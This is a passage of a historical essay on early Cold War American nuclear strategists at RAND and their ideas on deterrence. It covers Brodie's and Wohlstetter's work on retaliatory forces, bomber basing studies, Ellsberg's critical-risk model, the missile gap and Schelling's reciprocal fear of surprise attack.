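# Early Cold War US nuclear strategists and their influence on deterrence, arms control and AI competition

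## Who were the nuclear strategists, and what problem were they trying to solve?

The early Cold War nuclear strategists were a small group of American civilians who studied what atomic weapons could be used for and how to prevent their use. Between 1946 and the mid-1960s, they worked out most of the concepts that governments still use to discuss nuclear weapons. They were mainly economists, political scientists and mathematicians, and nearly all worked at some point for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that depended on Air Force contracts. Other writers have since applied their vocabulary to cyber conflict, biological weapons and, from about 2025, competition over advanced artificial intelligence.

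Their work centred on deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening harm greater than the gain from it. Soldiers and diplomats had practised deterrence for centuries, but after 1945 nuclear weapons made the threatened harm far greater, and it kept growing while the strategists wrote.

### The weapons, 1945 to 1960

One American atomic bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. A second hit Nagasaki three days later with the force of about twenty thousand tons of TNT, or twenty kilotons. For four years no other country had such a weapon, and the United States had only a few. They weighed more than 5,000 pounds each and were useful for little except destroying cities. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005), little deep thinking had yet gone into a strategy for them.

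The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. From then on, any American plan to bomb Soviet cities had to consider that the Soviets might bomb American cities.

The United States and the Soviet Union then tested thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bombs between 1952 and 1955. In these weapons, an atomic explosion sets off the fusion of hydrogen. The first American device, Mike, exploded in the Pacific on 1 November 1952 and destroyed the island of Elugelab. American Heritage's *The Birth of the RAND Corporation* (1983) puts its force at twelve megatons, equivalent to twelve million tons of TNT, while other accounts give a little over ten. By either figure, it was more than five hundred times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb.

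In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The same kind of rocket could carry a warhead to North America in about half an hour, while a bomber took many hours. Around 1960 the first intercontinental missiles entered service, as did American submarines that could fire missiles from underwater and were very hard to find.

Each strategist wrote about the forces of the day, so understanding their arguments requires knowing when they were writing. The first essays, in 1946, concerned a handful of bombs carried by propeller aircraft. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) still expected bombers to make up most of the American force in the early 1960s and warned against hoping for miracles from the missiles then under development.

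### RAND and the people

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces during the war, feared that the scientists who had helped him would return to universities and industry when it ended. In the autumn of 1945 he pledged ten million of the thirty million dollars left in his wartime research budget to a group of civilians inside the Douglas Aircraft Company who would study intercontinental warfare. This was Project RAND, short for "research and development". The arrangement with Douglas did not work out, and in May 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation. The Ford Foundation made it a loan and guaranteed another from a bank, which together gave RAND a million dollars to operate on, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*.

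RAND continued to work under Air Force contract. Its analysts liked having access to military secrets without taking direct orders from officers, but the Air Force was both their customer and the owner of the bombers. At first the staff came mostly from mathematics and engineering. In 1947 John Williams, the head of the mathematics division, argued for adding economists and social scientists, which allowed RAND to hire most of the people described below.

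Bernard Brodie (1910–1978) earned a doctorate in international relations at the University of Chicago and became known for his books on naval strategy. He was teaching at Yale when he edited *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), an early and lasting book on what the bomb meant for strategy. He moved to RAND in 1951. Schelling (1979), in *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND*, ranked him first among the founders of the profession, both in time and in distinction.

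Albert Wohlstetter (1913–1997) trained as a mathematical logician. He came to RAND as a consultant to its mathematicians, joined the staff in 1953, and became known there for a study of where to base American bombers. He advised policymakers throughout his career in strategy but never officially served as one.

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an economist with a Harvard doctorate who spent five years in the US foreign aid bureaus, starting with the Marshall Plan. He told Steelman, in *Thomas Schelling*, that negotiating there turned his attention to bargaining. He taught at Yale from 1953, spent 1958–59 at RAND and then went to Harvard. In the 1960s he also advised John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, on the Vietnam War, including the 1965 bombing campaign, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*. He shared the Nobel prize in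 economics in 2005.

Herman Kahn (1922–1983) was a physicist who did weapons calculations at RAND before he turned to strategy. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) drew more public anger than anything the others wrote, and in 1961 he helped found the Hudson Institute, a think tank.

William Kaufmann (1918–2008) studied at Yale, taught government and history there and at Princeton, joined RAND in 1956 and moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1961. MIT News' *William W. Kaufmann, professor emeritus of political science, 90* (2008) lists him as a Pentagon consultant under every president from Kennedy to Carter. The obituary *William W. Kaufmann* (2009) describes him as less famous but more influential than most of the "defense intellectuals", and reports that by the 1980s he had rejected much of his old thinking.

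Daniel Ellsberg (1931–2023), the youngest of the six, was a Harvard-trained economist who studied decisions under uncertainty and worked in RAND's economics department. He is best known for giving the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, to the press in 1971.

The strategists read one another's drafts. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thanked Brodie, Kaufmann and Schelling, among other colleagues, for their criticism. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not reach their views independently.

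### A weapon too destructive to use

In December 1951 four RAND analysts began a secret study of what hydrogen bombs would do. They were the physicist Ernst Plesset, Charles Hitch of the economics division, Jim Lipp of the missiles division, and Brodie. Plesset drew circles showing how far the blast, heat and radiation from bombs of one to twenty megatons would reach, and the others laid the circles over maps. According to American Heritage, fifty-five twenty-megaton bombs would wipe out the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill thirty-five million people, even with wartime shelters. Hitch and Brodie then looked for ways to hit industry while sparing people, but still estimated ten or eleven million deaths. Lipp studied a hypothetical battle in Western Europe. In his best case nearly two million people would die, and after three weeks he left the project.

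Brodie drew the strategic conclusions. He had earlier seen no way to reconcile atomic war with the dictum of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist, that war continues policy by other means. He now read it as a test of whether the violence of a war was in some proportion to its objective. He concluded that the hydrogen bomb failed this test because the Soviet Union would retaliate in kind if bombed, and "national objectives cannot be consonant with national suicide".

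He still saw uses for the bomb, and he agreed with Hitch and Plesset that the United States should build it. Like nearly everyone around him, he assumed that the Soviet Union would always have more soldiers in Europe, and he thought nuclear weapons might stop an invading army without any attack on cities. He later changed his mind about this more than once. Before the hydrogen bomb, he had already suggested sparing Soviet cities early in a war so that the United States could bargain with the threat of destroying them. These were all attempts to solve the problem the whole group shared, which was how to gain politically from a weapon that would also ruin the country that used it.

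If using nuclear weapons would be ruinous, they are useful only as a threat, and most of the strategists' vocabulary describes what a threat needs in order to work. A first strike is a nuclear attack that aims to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. Second-strike capability is the ability to survive such an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. Having many bombs does not guarantee this ability, because a large force parked on a few airfields may be destroyed within the first hour. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961, claimed publicly that the United States had second-strike capability and could absorb a surprise attack and launch a retaliatory strike "fully capable of destroying the Soviet target system" (quoted in U.S. Naval Institute, 1964).

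Counterforce means aiming at an opponent's military forces, and countervalue means aiming at its cities and industry. The chart *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* shows the damage a country could do in an all-out countervalue second strike after absorbing an all-out counterforce first strike. This is presumably always less than the damage it could do by striking first, and much of the strategists' work concerned the size of the difference.

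Extended deterrence is a threat to use one's own weapons to defend an ally. The threat can be quite indirect, as in the U.S. Naval Institute article's example of a Secretary of State who announces that the United States will "fight" for its rights in Berlin and leaves the Soviet government to work out what that might involve. Threats made on an ally's behalf are harder to believe than a promise to avenge an attack on oneself, because carrying them out invites attack on cities that were safe until then.

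### Systems analysis and game theory

*The Science of Strategy* identifies systems analysis and game theory as RAND's two characteristic methods. Systems analysis grew out of wartime operational research, in which scientists used combat records to improve tactics. In 1941, for example, British aircraft set their depth charges to explode a hundred feet down, since the average submarine had time to dive that far. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett and his colleagues noticed that a submarine at that depth had usually escaped anyway, because the pilot could no longer tell where it was, so the submarines worth attacking were those caught near the surface. Blackett's group recommended a setting of twenty-five feet, and the results improved so sharply that captured crews thought the British had a new explosive.

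Systems analysts asked similar questions about weapons that did not yet exist. They set an objective, listed ways to meet it, and compared the estimated cost of each and its likely performance against an enemy who adapts. Wohlstetter, for example, examined the effect of spreading bombers over more bases. This would force the attacker to send a bigger raid, which radar could detect more easily. But each new base would be expensive to build and run, while the enemy would need only one more weapon to target it. Beyond some point, the defender would spend more on adding bases than the attacker would spend on countering them.

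The method depends on accurate estimates, and Wohlstetter knew how poor these could be. His colleagues had reviewed early claims for missiles and aircraft and found large errors, nearly all of them optimistic. For example, the estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957.

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who consulted for RAND from the end of 1947, set it out in a 1928 paper and, with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in a 1944 book. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. Whatever the other does, each gets a shorter sentence by informing, so both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. Replacing "inform" with "build more bombs" gives a bleak model of an arms race. The bleak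 result comes from the payoffs in that one game, and other payoffs give other results, so American Heritage's description of the theory as "the perfect intellectual rationale for the Cold War" seems too strong. By 1958 Schelling wanted to turn the whole field towards bargaining, where opponents also have interests in common.

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) used a table to show the decision that worried strategists, whether to launch an all-out nuclear attack or wait. The version below shows only the Soviet side, with illustrative numbers for how Soviet leaders might rate each outcome.

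| | United States waits | United States strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union waits | 100 (no all-out war) | 0 (the United States strikes first) |
| Soviet Union strikes | 60 (the Soviet Union strikes first) | 60 (the Soviet Union strikes first) |

Ellsberg's formula gives a Soviet decision to strike the same value whatever the Americans were about to do, hence the two 60s. Peace is the best outcome here, yet deterrence can still fail. Let *q* be the probability, in Soviet eyes, of an American attack. Waiting is then worth 100 × (1 − *q*) + 0 × *q*, and striking is worth 60. The two are equal at *q* = 0.4, and above that a Soviet strike looks better than waiting. Ellsberg named this threshold the critical risk. In general:

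critical risk = (value of peace − value of striking first) ÷ (value of peace − value of suffering the first strike)

If the United States moved its weapons to submarines, a Soviet first strike would achieve little and bring heavy retaliation. If the value of striking first dropped from 60 to 20 as a result, the critical risk would rise to 0.8, and Soviet leaders would need to be fairly sure of an American attack before they preferred to strike. Second-strike capability makes deterrence more reliable in the sense that it raises this critical risk.

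Nobody knew the actual numbers. Ellsberg also listed ways deterrence could fail even when the calculations implied it should work, such as impulsive leaders or subordinates acting without authority. He wrote of the table that "at most, it is a machine for asking useful questions".

### What would count as influence

It is hard to tell whether any of this changed what governments did, partly because "influence" can mean several things. The strategists might have given officials wording, shifted money from one weapon to another, changed the targets and timing in the war plans, or shaped treaties. They might also have spread habits of thought, so that people who had never read their work asked the same questions. Evidence for one kind of influence is often poor evidence for the others.

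A strategist's wording is the easiest part of his work to borrow. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary in Air & Space Forces Magazine, took its title from Wohlstetter, along with his point that only forces that can survive an attack deter one. It then concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming", although Wohlstetter had warned that matching or exceeding the enemy's striking force was the wrong way to think about deterrence.

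President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, two years before the RAND team briefed its study of the bomb to him and others in Washington in early 1952. American Heritage nonetheless credits the briefings with helping to win a go-ahead for the bomb. They may have eased later decisions, such as the one to open a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Brodie's main point, that bombing cities no longer served any purpose, made little impression on those who heard it.

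Pentagon appointments are also evidence of RAND's influence. McNamara made Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller and put Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, in charge of systems analysis. These appointments gave RAND's methods influence over budgets, but they do not show that anyone rewrote the target lists.

The broadest claims about the strategists' influence come from people with a stake in them. RAND's *Our History* credits its researchers with theories that helped to forestall the use of nuclear weapons. That claim is nearly impossible to test, because the absence of a war can have many causes. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), a collection with commentaries by Wohlstetter's colleagues and students, quotes the judgment that probably no civilian analyst had more influence in the nuclear age than Wohlstetter. *American Heritage*, by contrast, says that policy makers shrank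 from the theories whenever they thought of applying them in a real crisis. If that is right, the strategists' influence is more likely to be found in budgets and habits of thought than in decisions made in a crisis.

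## Does having the bomb deter by itself, or must deterrence be built?

Brodie was thirty-five and still working on sea power when the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he dropped that subject within days and started on *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), which was circulating in draft by February 1946.

Over the next fifteen years, strategists gave two answers to the question of what makes the bomb deter. One was that a country with even a few bombs is safe, because no sane enemy would risk being hit by them. The other was that bombs deter only if they can survive an attack, which takes planning and money. Wohlstetter gave the second answer. Brodie, though easily associated with the first, stood somewhere between the two.

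### Brodie and Borden in 1946

Brodie's second chapter, *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), started from premises he had defended in his first. He had argued that an enemy could wipe out a country's cities in a day, and that there was no good reason to expect a specific defence against the bomb. He had also argued that the great powers were already within striking range of one another, and that even a large lead in bombs and aircraft gave no real security.

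The premise about defence came from air defence in the Second World War. Destroying a city with ordinary explosives took many raids, so defenders could wear the attacker down. If they shot down one bomber in ten on every raid, only about a third of the attacking force would be left after ten raids. An atomic attacker needs to get through only once, and at the same loss rate nine bombers in ten would arrive on the first raid. Brodie thought the bomb allowed years of destruction to happen in days, but he did not think it would necessarily make war more violent, since TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as thoroughly.

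Having more bombs than an enemy lost much of its value for a similar reason. Brodie argued that if 2,000 bombs were enough to ruin either of two countries, a country with 6,000 would have little advantage over one with 2,000.

Many people concluded from this that armed forces no longer mattered, or that the bomb favoured whoever struck first. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built it, called it "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no need to fear retaliation. A country that expected to lose its own cities within hours or days of destroying its enemy's would gain little from surprise, and even a guaranteed victory would not be worth the loss. It might evacuate its people when its bombers struck, but it could not move its factories.

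Brodie therefore argued that the first step in any American security programme was to guarantee that the United States could retaliate in kind. The military had existed mainly to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

Brodie did not think the bomb would deter simply by existing. If a country could use it without fear of retaliation, the bomb would encourage aggression, so planners had to look for every situation in which that fear would be weak. For example, a country might cheat on an agreement to ban the bomb and gain a secret monopoly, or one power might get far ahead in rockets. A single bomb on Washington might kill the president, his successors and the military command. Brodie worried most that American officers would fail to adapt. He pointed to the admirals who had spent years before Pearl Harbor denying that aircraft threatened battleships,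 but had never fitted the anti-aircraft guns that might have made the ships safe.

However, Brodie thought deterrence required only a good chance of retaliation, or even just a belief that there was a good chance. This was the main point that Wohlstetter's work later challenged. Brodie also thought that rockets with a range of thousands of miles were still far off, but the Soviet Union tested one eleven years later. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) acknowledges that some of his predictions were wrong but ranks nobody above him for foresight about the nuclear future.

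William Borden, a former bomber pilot studying law at Yale, came to a different view the same year in *There Will Be No Time*. He had seen a German V-2 rocket fly past his aircraft toward England, and he expected the next war to open with atomic rockets. He argued that using them on cities would be a waste, because the victim's forces would survive to hit back. A sensible attacker would target the enemy's bombs, bases and launchers. The war would then be a short fight between two nuclear forces, and cities would matter little. Borden wanted the United States to prepare to win that fight, while Brodie thought victory would be worthless.

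If Borden was right, though, an attacker would target the forces Brodie was counting on for retaliation, and neither man had worked out how many would survive.

### Where to put the bombers

RAND began those calculations in the summer of 1951 to answer questions from Air Force headquarters staff. According to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had the work sped up in 1952, and the analysts finished it in 1953 and briefed it widely. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), usually cited as R-266, sets out the full analysis.

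The question was where the Strategic Air Command (SAC) should base the Air Force's long-range bombers between 1956 and 1961. About 1,600 B-47 medium bombers would make up most of the force. A B-47 could hit a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. The targets were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States, along routes that avoided the worst of the Soviet defences. The existing plan was to keep most of the bombers at home in peacetime and fly them to overseas bases when war broke out.

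Forward bases saved fuel and gave American bombers a choice of routes, including southern ones they could fly in darkness. But the bases were also close to Soviet bombers. Wohlstetter and colleagues compared four basing systems: advanced bases overseas, intermediate bases further back, US bases with refuelling from tanker aircraft, and US bases with refuelling during brief stops at overseas bases.

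The home bases were less safe than they looked. If the Soviet Union aimed 120 bombs at SAC in a single mass raid, and the bases got too little warning, 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers would be lost. With enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the loss would be under 20 per cent. Bombers overseas mostly could not escape this way, because five-sixths of the planned overseas bases were within a hundred miles of the sea and radar would detect an attack too late.

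A bigger attack could overwhelm other protection. Parking aircraft further apart on a base would cut the expected loss to a forty-kiloton bomb from 80 to 22 per cent, but a bomb eight times as powerful would raise it to 70 per cent.

The analysts then calculated how much each system would cost over three years if it had to destroy the same Soviet industrial targets while Soviet bombers attacked its bases. The table gives their results for three of the systems, in billions of dollars. The last column shows how many spare B-47s the advanced overseas system would need just to replace aircraft destroyed on the ground.

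| Soviet bombs aimed at SAC | US bases, refuelling in the air | US bases, refuelling on the ground overseas | Advanced overseas bases | Spare bombers for ground losses, advanced bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36.0 | 18.3 | 28.4 | 580 |
| 120 | 41.8 | 22.3 | 42.5 | 1,500 |
| 240 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 59.8 | 3,020 |

The money for the air-refuelled system went to tankers, and much of the money for the advanced overseas system went to bombers that never took off. Intermediate bases were no better. A system based in Labrador and Newfoundland would cost $50.5 billion even against thirty bombs, because its bombers would be far enough from their targets to need many tankers but still too exposed to escape an attack.

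Refuelling on the ground came out best because a bomber near enemy territory would be on the runway for only two or three hours, at irregular times. An attacker who bombed the base would usually hit an empty runway and some fuel pumps. The result also depended less on guesses about the Soviet Union. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, the cost of the preferred system rises by about $12 billion, and that of the advanced overseas system by about $31 billion. (The bottom row also assumes that the Soviets strike twice for every American strike from the overseas bases.)

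Wohlstetter and colleagues did not expect their main remedy to work for long. Evacuation needs warning, and they noted that a long-range missile might one day arrive with practically none.

### The force that survives but cannot fight

The 1956 sequel, R-290, covered the missile threat and examined the home bases more closely. In one of its simulated attacks, set in 1961, about 500 Soviet heavy bombers with one-megaton bombs crossed the Arctic radar line and flew straight for SAC's bases. Although the Americans had more than four hours' warning on average and their defences performed well, about 120 bombers got through and dropped their bombs. Only 12 per cent of SAC's aircraft escaped ready for combat.

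Most of the others survived the first wave too. But they had taken off without full crews or working bombing systems, or had landed at fields with no fuel, where a second wave could hit them. So a force could lose its ability to retaliate without losing most of its aircraft.

This attack was fairly favorable to the defense, since a sensible enemy would try to avoid the radar. RAND calculated that by 1960 the Bear, a Soviet turboprop bomber, would have the range to fly by way of Mexico and attack Omaha from the south, where there was little radar. Official war games had missed this problem because their designers fixed the amount of warning in advance. In those games, SAC still retaliated after a Soviet attack devastated the United States, and officers took this as proof that the plans worked.

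RAND did not think spies could give reliable warning of a Soviet attack. It thought the best answer an intelligence service could give, if asked whether an attack was coming, was "Perhaps". On 26 November 1941, an American staff conference judged a Japanese attack unlikely because the risks to Japan were too great. Japanese planners had put the odds of success at Pearl Harbor at about even, or slightly worse in most opinions, but Japan attacked anyway.

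RAND listed about fifty remedies, including radar further south, faster decisions to send the bombers up, spare airfields, better communications and shelters against missiles. Together they would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence, and required an immediate commitment of less than $60 million. RAND took no position on whether the country needed more bombers, but it argued that a large unprotected force might invite attack, because an enemy who could win only by striking first would have a reason to do so. Schelling later modelled how fear of such a strike could grow on both sides.

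### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

Both reports were secret, but in 1958 Wohlstetter made the argument publicly in "The Delicate Balance of Terror". He was arguing against the many people, including Winston Churchill and George Kennan, who believed that hydrogen bombs on both sides had made all-out war nearly impossible.

The journalist Richard Rovere took this view, writing that if the Russians had 10,000 warheads and missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, an attack would still appeal only to a madman. Wohlstetter pointed out that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would arrive. Even if each bomber had its own distant base and a shelter strong enough to survive anywhere outside the crater, the Russians could aim a thousand missiles at each, and Wohlstetter put a bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million. Each missile would need only a 1.4 per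 cent chance of destroying its target for this to hold, because the chance that all thousand would fail is 0.986 to the power of 1,000.

A retaliating force has to do more than survive. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles, and a weapon that fails at any of them contributes nothing. The table below starts with 1,000 bombers and multiplies by the odds of success at each step. The odds are illustrative, not Wohlstetter's, though the survival figure is in the middle of the range in R-266 for an attack with too little warning.

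| Hurdle | One of the difficulties Wohlstetter named | Illustrative odds | Bombers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the force running in peacetime | Cost, accidents and false alarms | 0.7 | 700 |
| Survive the attack | Little warning of missiles fired from the sea | 0.2 | 140 |
| Decide to retaliate and send the order | Jammed radio, destroyed communication centres | 0.9 | 126 |
| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel | Meeting tankers, using bases near the enemy | 0.8 | 101 |
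| Get past fighters and missiles | Too few aircraft, or too few decoys | 0.6 | 60 |
| Destroy the target | Shelters and evacuated cities | 0.7 | 42 |

So a thousand bombers would make 42 successful attacks. If the United States bought another thousand and nothing else changed, that number would rise to about 85. If it instead raised the original bombers' chance of surviving from 0.2 to 0.8, the number would rise to about 169.

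Even this overstates the weakened force's chances, because the odds affect one another. When fewer bombers get off the ground, the defending fighters can shoot down a larger share of them. The attacker also had a cost advantage. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile that could destroy it on the ground about $16 million. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the ratio was still about ten to one.

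Forty-two hydrogen bombs would be a catastrophe for any country, but Wohlstetter gave two reasons why they might not deter the Soviet Union. He noted that the country had recovered from the Second World War after losing more than twenty million people, and argued that with careful planning its leaders might expect to lose considerably fewer in a nuclear war. He also calculated that killing half the people in a city of 900,000 would take five half-megaton weapons if the city had no shelters, about sixty if it had strong shelters, and over a thousand if it had deep rock shelters. The second argument is weaker, because the Soviet Union had no such shelters for most of its people.

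His second reply was that deterrence is "a matter of comparative risks". Soviet leaders might be facing defeat in a smaller war, a revolt spreading through Eastern Europe or what looked like an imminent American attack. Striking first would then only have to look better than waiting, as in Ellsberg's table. The argument holds even if leaders care about losing cities, but it depends on a crisis bad enough to make those losses seem acceptable. Systems analysis cannot show how often such crises happen.

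He applied the same test to Thor and Jupiter, the medium-range missiles the United States was about to station in Europe. They had to be based near Soviet forces, they used liquid oxygen that could not stay in the tank for long, and a host government might have to approve a launch. They would probably not survive a Soviet attack and retaliate, but they could do a lot of damage in a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, so Soviet planners might see them as preparation for one.

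### Brodie comes closer to Wohlstetter

In 1946 Brodie had mostly just urged that the retaliatory force be kept safe. In *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959), he treated its safety as the first requirement of deterrence, to be met with hardened bases and constant readiness. He also described the peculiar difficulty of keeping a force ready to act at a moment's notice, year after year, when it would succeed only if it was never used.

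Some American officers and commentators had favored a different remedy for a vulnerable force, which was to attack the Soviet Union before it became strong enough to attack the United States. They argued that war was inevitable, that the side striking first would have an enormous advantage, and that the American lead was disappearing. Brodie answered at length that nobody had shown war was inevitable, and that striking first meant starting a certain catastrophe to avoid a possible one. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2012) reprints, he called it "somewhat bizarre" to choose something so terrible mainly because "we or our heirs" would be too stupid to handle the problem later.

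RAND had already made a practical objection to preventive war in R-290. An American government could not decide on such an attack without long discussion among many people, and the secret might get out. While preparing, the country would also need a protected force to stop the Soviets from striking first, so choosing preventive war would not remove the need to protect the bombers.

### What changed, and how much of it was RAND's doing

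By 1958 the Air Force had brought many of its bombers home and was using overseas bases mainly for refuelling, as R-266 had recommended. The study may have influenced these changes, since the briefings came in 1953 and the plans changed from early 1954. But Wohlstetter and his colleagues themselves wrote that Air Force planning was already moving towards the system they preferred, and that SAC already intended to use its heavy bombers in much the same way. The growth of the Soviet stockpile would have led any planner towards a similar system.

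Historians are similarly divided. Bruce Smith's 1966 history of RAND includes a long case study of the base project and treats it as a clear example of research changing policy. Fred Kaplan is more sceptical in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). General Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC until 1957, had his own reasons for wanting to operate from the United States, and he did not intend to keep his bombers on the ground waiting for a Soviet attack. If Kaplan is right, SAC accepted the recommendation about bases without sharing the worry behind it. It seems most likely that RAND sped up the change and supplied the best case for it.

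SAC began keeping bombers on ground alert, with crews beside loaded aircraft, in October 1957 and had one-third of the force on alert by 1960. President Kennedy raised the target to half in 1961. R-290 had called for faster reactions, but it also noted that SAC was already planning to keep a third of its force on alert. During the 1960s SAC also kept a small number of armed bombers in the air, until a crash in Greenland in 1968 ended the practice. Wohlstetter's admirers also credit him with the "fail-safe" procedure, in which bombers take off on warning and turn back unless they receive an order to go on, so that a commander can protect the force without starting a war.

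The biggest improvements came from missiles. Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that could wait in an underground silo for long periods, entered service in 1962. RAND can fairly claim some credit here, since R-290 had recommended shelters. Early Soviet missiles were expected to miss by two to five nautical miles, so a strong enough shelter would survive most shots. The Polaris submarine, which went on its first patrol in November 1960, was the Navy's project. Wohlstetter had agreed that submarines would survive an attack well, but he doubted that orders would reach them and that their small warheads could destroy shelters.

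The deployment of Thor and Jupiter missiles is evidence against RAND's influence. Despite Wohlstetter's criticism, the United States put Thors in Britain and Jupiters in Italy and Turkey to reassure its allies after Sputnik. It removed them all in 1963.

### Blackett's objection and the missile gap

Blackett, the physicist whose group had corrected the depth charges, wrote in 1956 that if air power really had abolished global war, the urgent question was how little effort would keep it abolished. Wohlstetter quoted this as an example of complacency. He also pointed out that Blackett had thought it safe to assume the military had no secret invention that would upset his calculations, and a few pages later had doubted reports that a hydrogen bomb could fit on an intercontinental missile. By 1958 those reports were widely known to be correct.

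Blackett returned to the argument in the magazine *Encounter* in 1961. He thought the balance was not delicate, because an attacker would need a huge superiority in numbers and nearly perfect execution. A handful of surviving hydrogen bombs would be enough to ruin the attacker's own country. He thought American analysts had too readily assumed that the Soviet Union had the forces for such an attack and was willing to gamble on it.

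The question of forces, at least, was soon answered. After Sputnik, American politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", a period in the early 1960s when the Soviet Union would have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 of them by 1961, or 1962 at the latest. In February 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 for mid-1961, and by June 1961 they had reduced the estimate to between 50 and 100. Satellites were now photographing the Soviet Union, and on 21 September 1961 the agencies estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers and expected no marked increase in the following months. Later accounts put the number at about half a dozen.

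SAC had planned to have fifty-five bases in the United States by 1962. With twenty-five missiles that all worked perfectly, the Soviet Union could have hit fewer than half of those bases and none of the submarines at sea. It had also built fewer than half of the 500 heavy bombers in RAND's simulated attack. RAND's analysts thought they were being cautious by using intelligence figures, or lower ones, because intelligence had underestimated Soviet progress before. Wohlstetter had warned Blackett about the dangers of reasoning without access to secrets, but in this case the secret estimates were wrong.

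Blackett was therefore right that the Soviet Union could not have disarmed the United States in the early 1960s. But the missile gap does not settle whether nuclear forces in general are hard to protect, and the Soviet missiles are good evidence that they are. There were very few of them, they stood on open launch pads, and they took hours to fuel. Once satellites had found them, they had most of the weaknesses that Wohlstetter had described in American forces.

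Yet the United States did not attack. This fits Brodie's 1946 view that a fair chance of retaliation is enough to deter, and Blackett's view that governments do not gamble on calculations like these. It also fits the simpler explanation that American leaders did not want to start a war, in which case we can learn little from it about deterrence.

The two sides were also closer on cost than their language suggests. Wohlstetter called deterrence difficult, but the programme he had in mind would have added about 5% to planned US spending on SAC and its defence. For a rich country with a large bomber force, the hard part was noticing the weak points and getting the Air Force to fix them. The Soviet Union had further to go, and didn't have large numbers of missiles in silos and modern missile submarines at sea until the second half of the 1960s.

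## Why might two sides that both want peace attack each other?

Two governments that both prefer peace might still go to war, because each fears that the other is about to attack. Schelling took up this problem in early 1958, while on leave in London from Yale. Wohlstetter's calculations had concerned an enemy that might attack on purpose. Schelling wrote about the danger of mutual fear in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which he reprinted as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

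In October 1957, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) began keeping bombers on alert, and under its fail-safe procedure they could take off on a warning that might be false. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019), a history of the idea of stability, recounts that when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles heard the procedure described in April 1958, he immediately saw that Soviet commanders might mistake such a flight for a real attack and strike first. That month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, imagined Soviet and American bombers meeting over the Arctic after a false alarm, each fleet taking the other as proof that war had begun. He had read a press report that SAC had already launched bombers several times after meteorites or birds appeared on radar screens.

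### The burglar

Schelling's example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Each has a reason to fire in self-defence because he fears the other will do the same. These small suspicions seem likely to reinforce each other until somebody fires. Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen to people who calculate correctly, or only to people who panic.

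In a simple version of Ellsberg's model, the critical risk is the probability of an enemy attack above which a government does better to strike first. Suppose peace is worth 1, suffering a first strike 0, and striking first *s*. The critical risk is then 1 − *s*. If the opponent's bombers stand in the open and *s* is 0.7, the critical risk is 0.3. If protecting the bombers lowers *s* to 0.2, the critical risk rises to 0.8.

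Ellsberg also applied the idea to both sides at once, using the example of the exposed American missiles in Europe that Wohlstetter had criticised. These missiles would make an American first strike more damaging, so Soviet leaders would have more to lose by waiting, and the Soviet critical risk would fall. The missiles would also make striking first more attractive to the United States, so the American critical risk would fall too. Soviet leaders could see this and might then think an American attack more likely. Ellsberg thought Schelling's reciprocal fear mattered most when both critical risks were low, because even an ambiguous radar warning might then make a strike look reasonable.

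### When suspicion feeds on itself

In his model, Schelling gave each side some chance of attacking against its own interest, through madness, error or a misjudgment of what it stood to gain, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. In his example, each side valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attacks at 0 and being surprised at −0.5.

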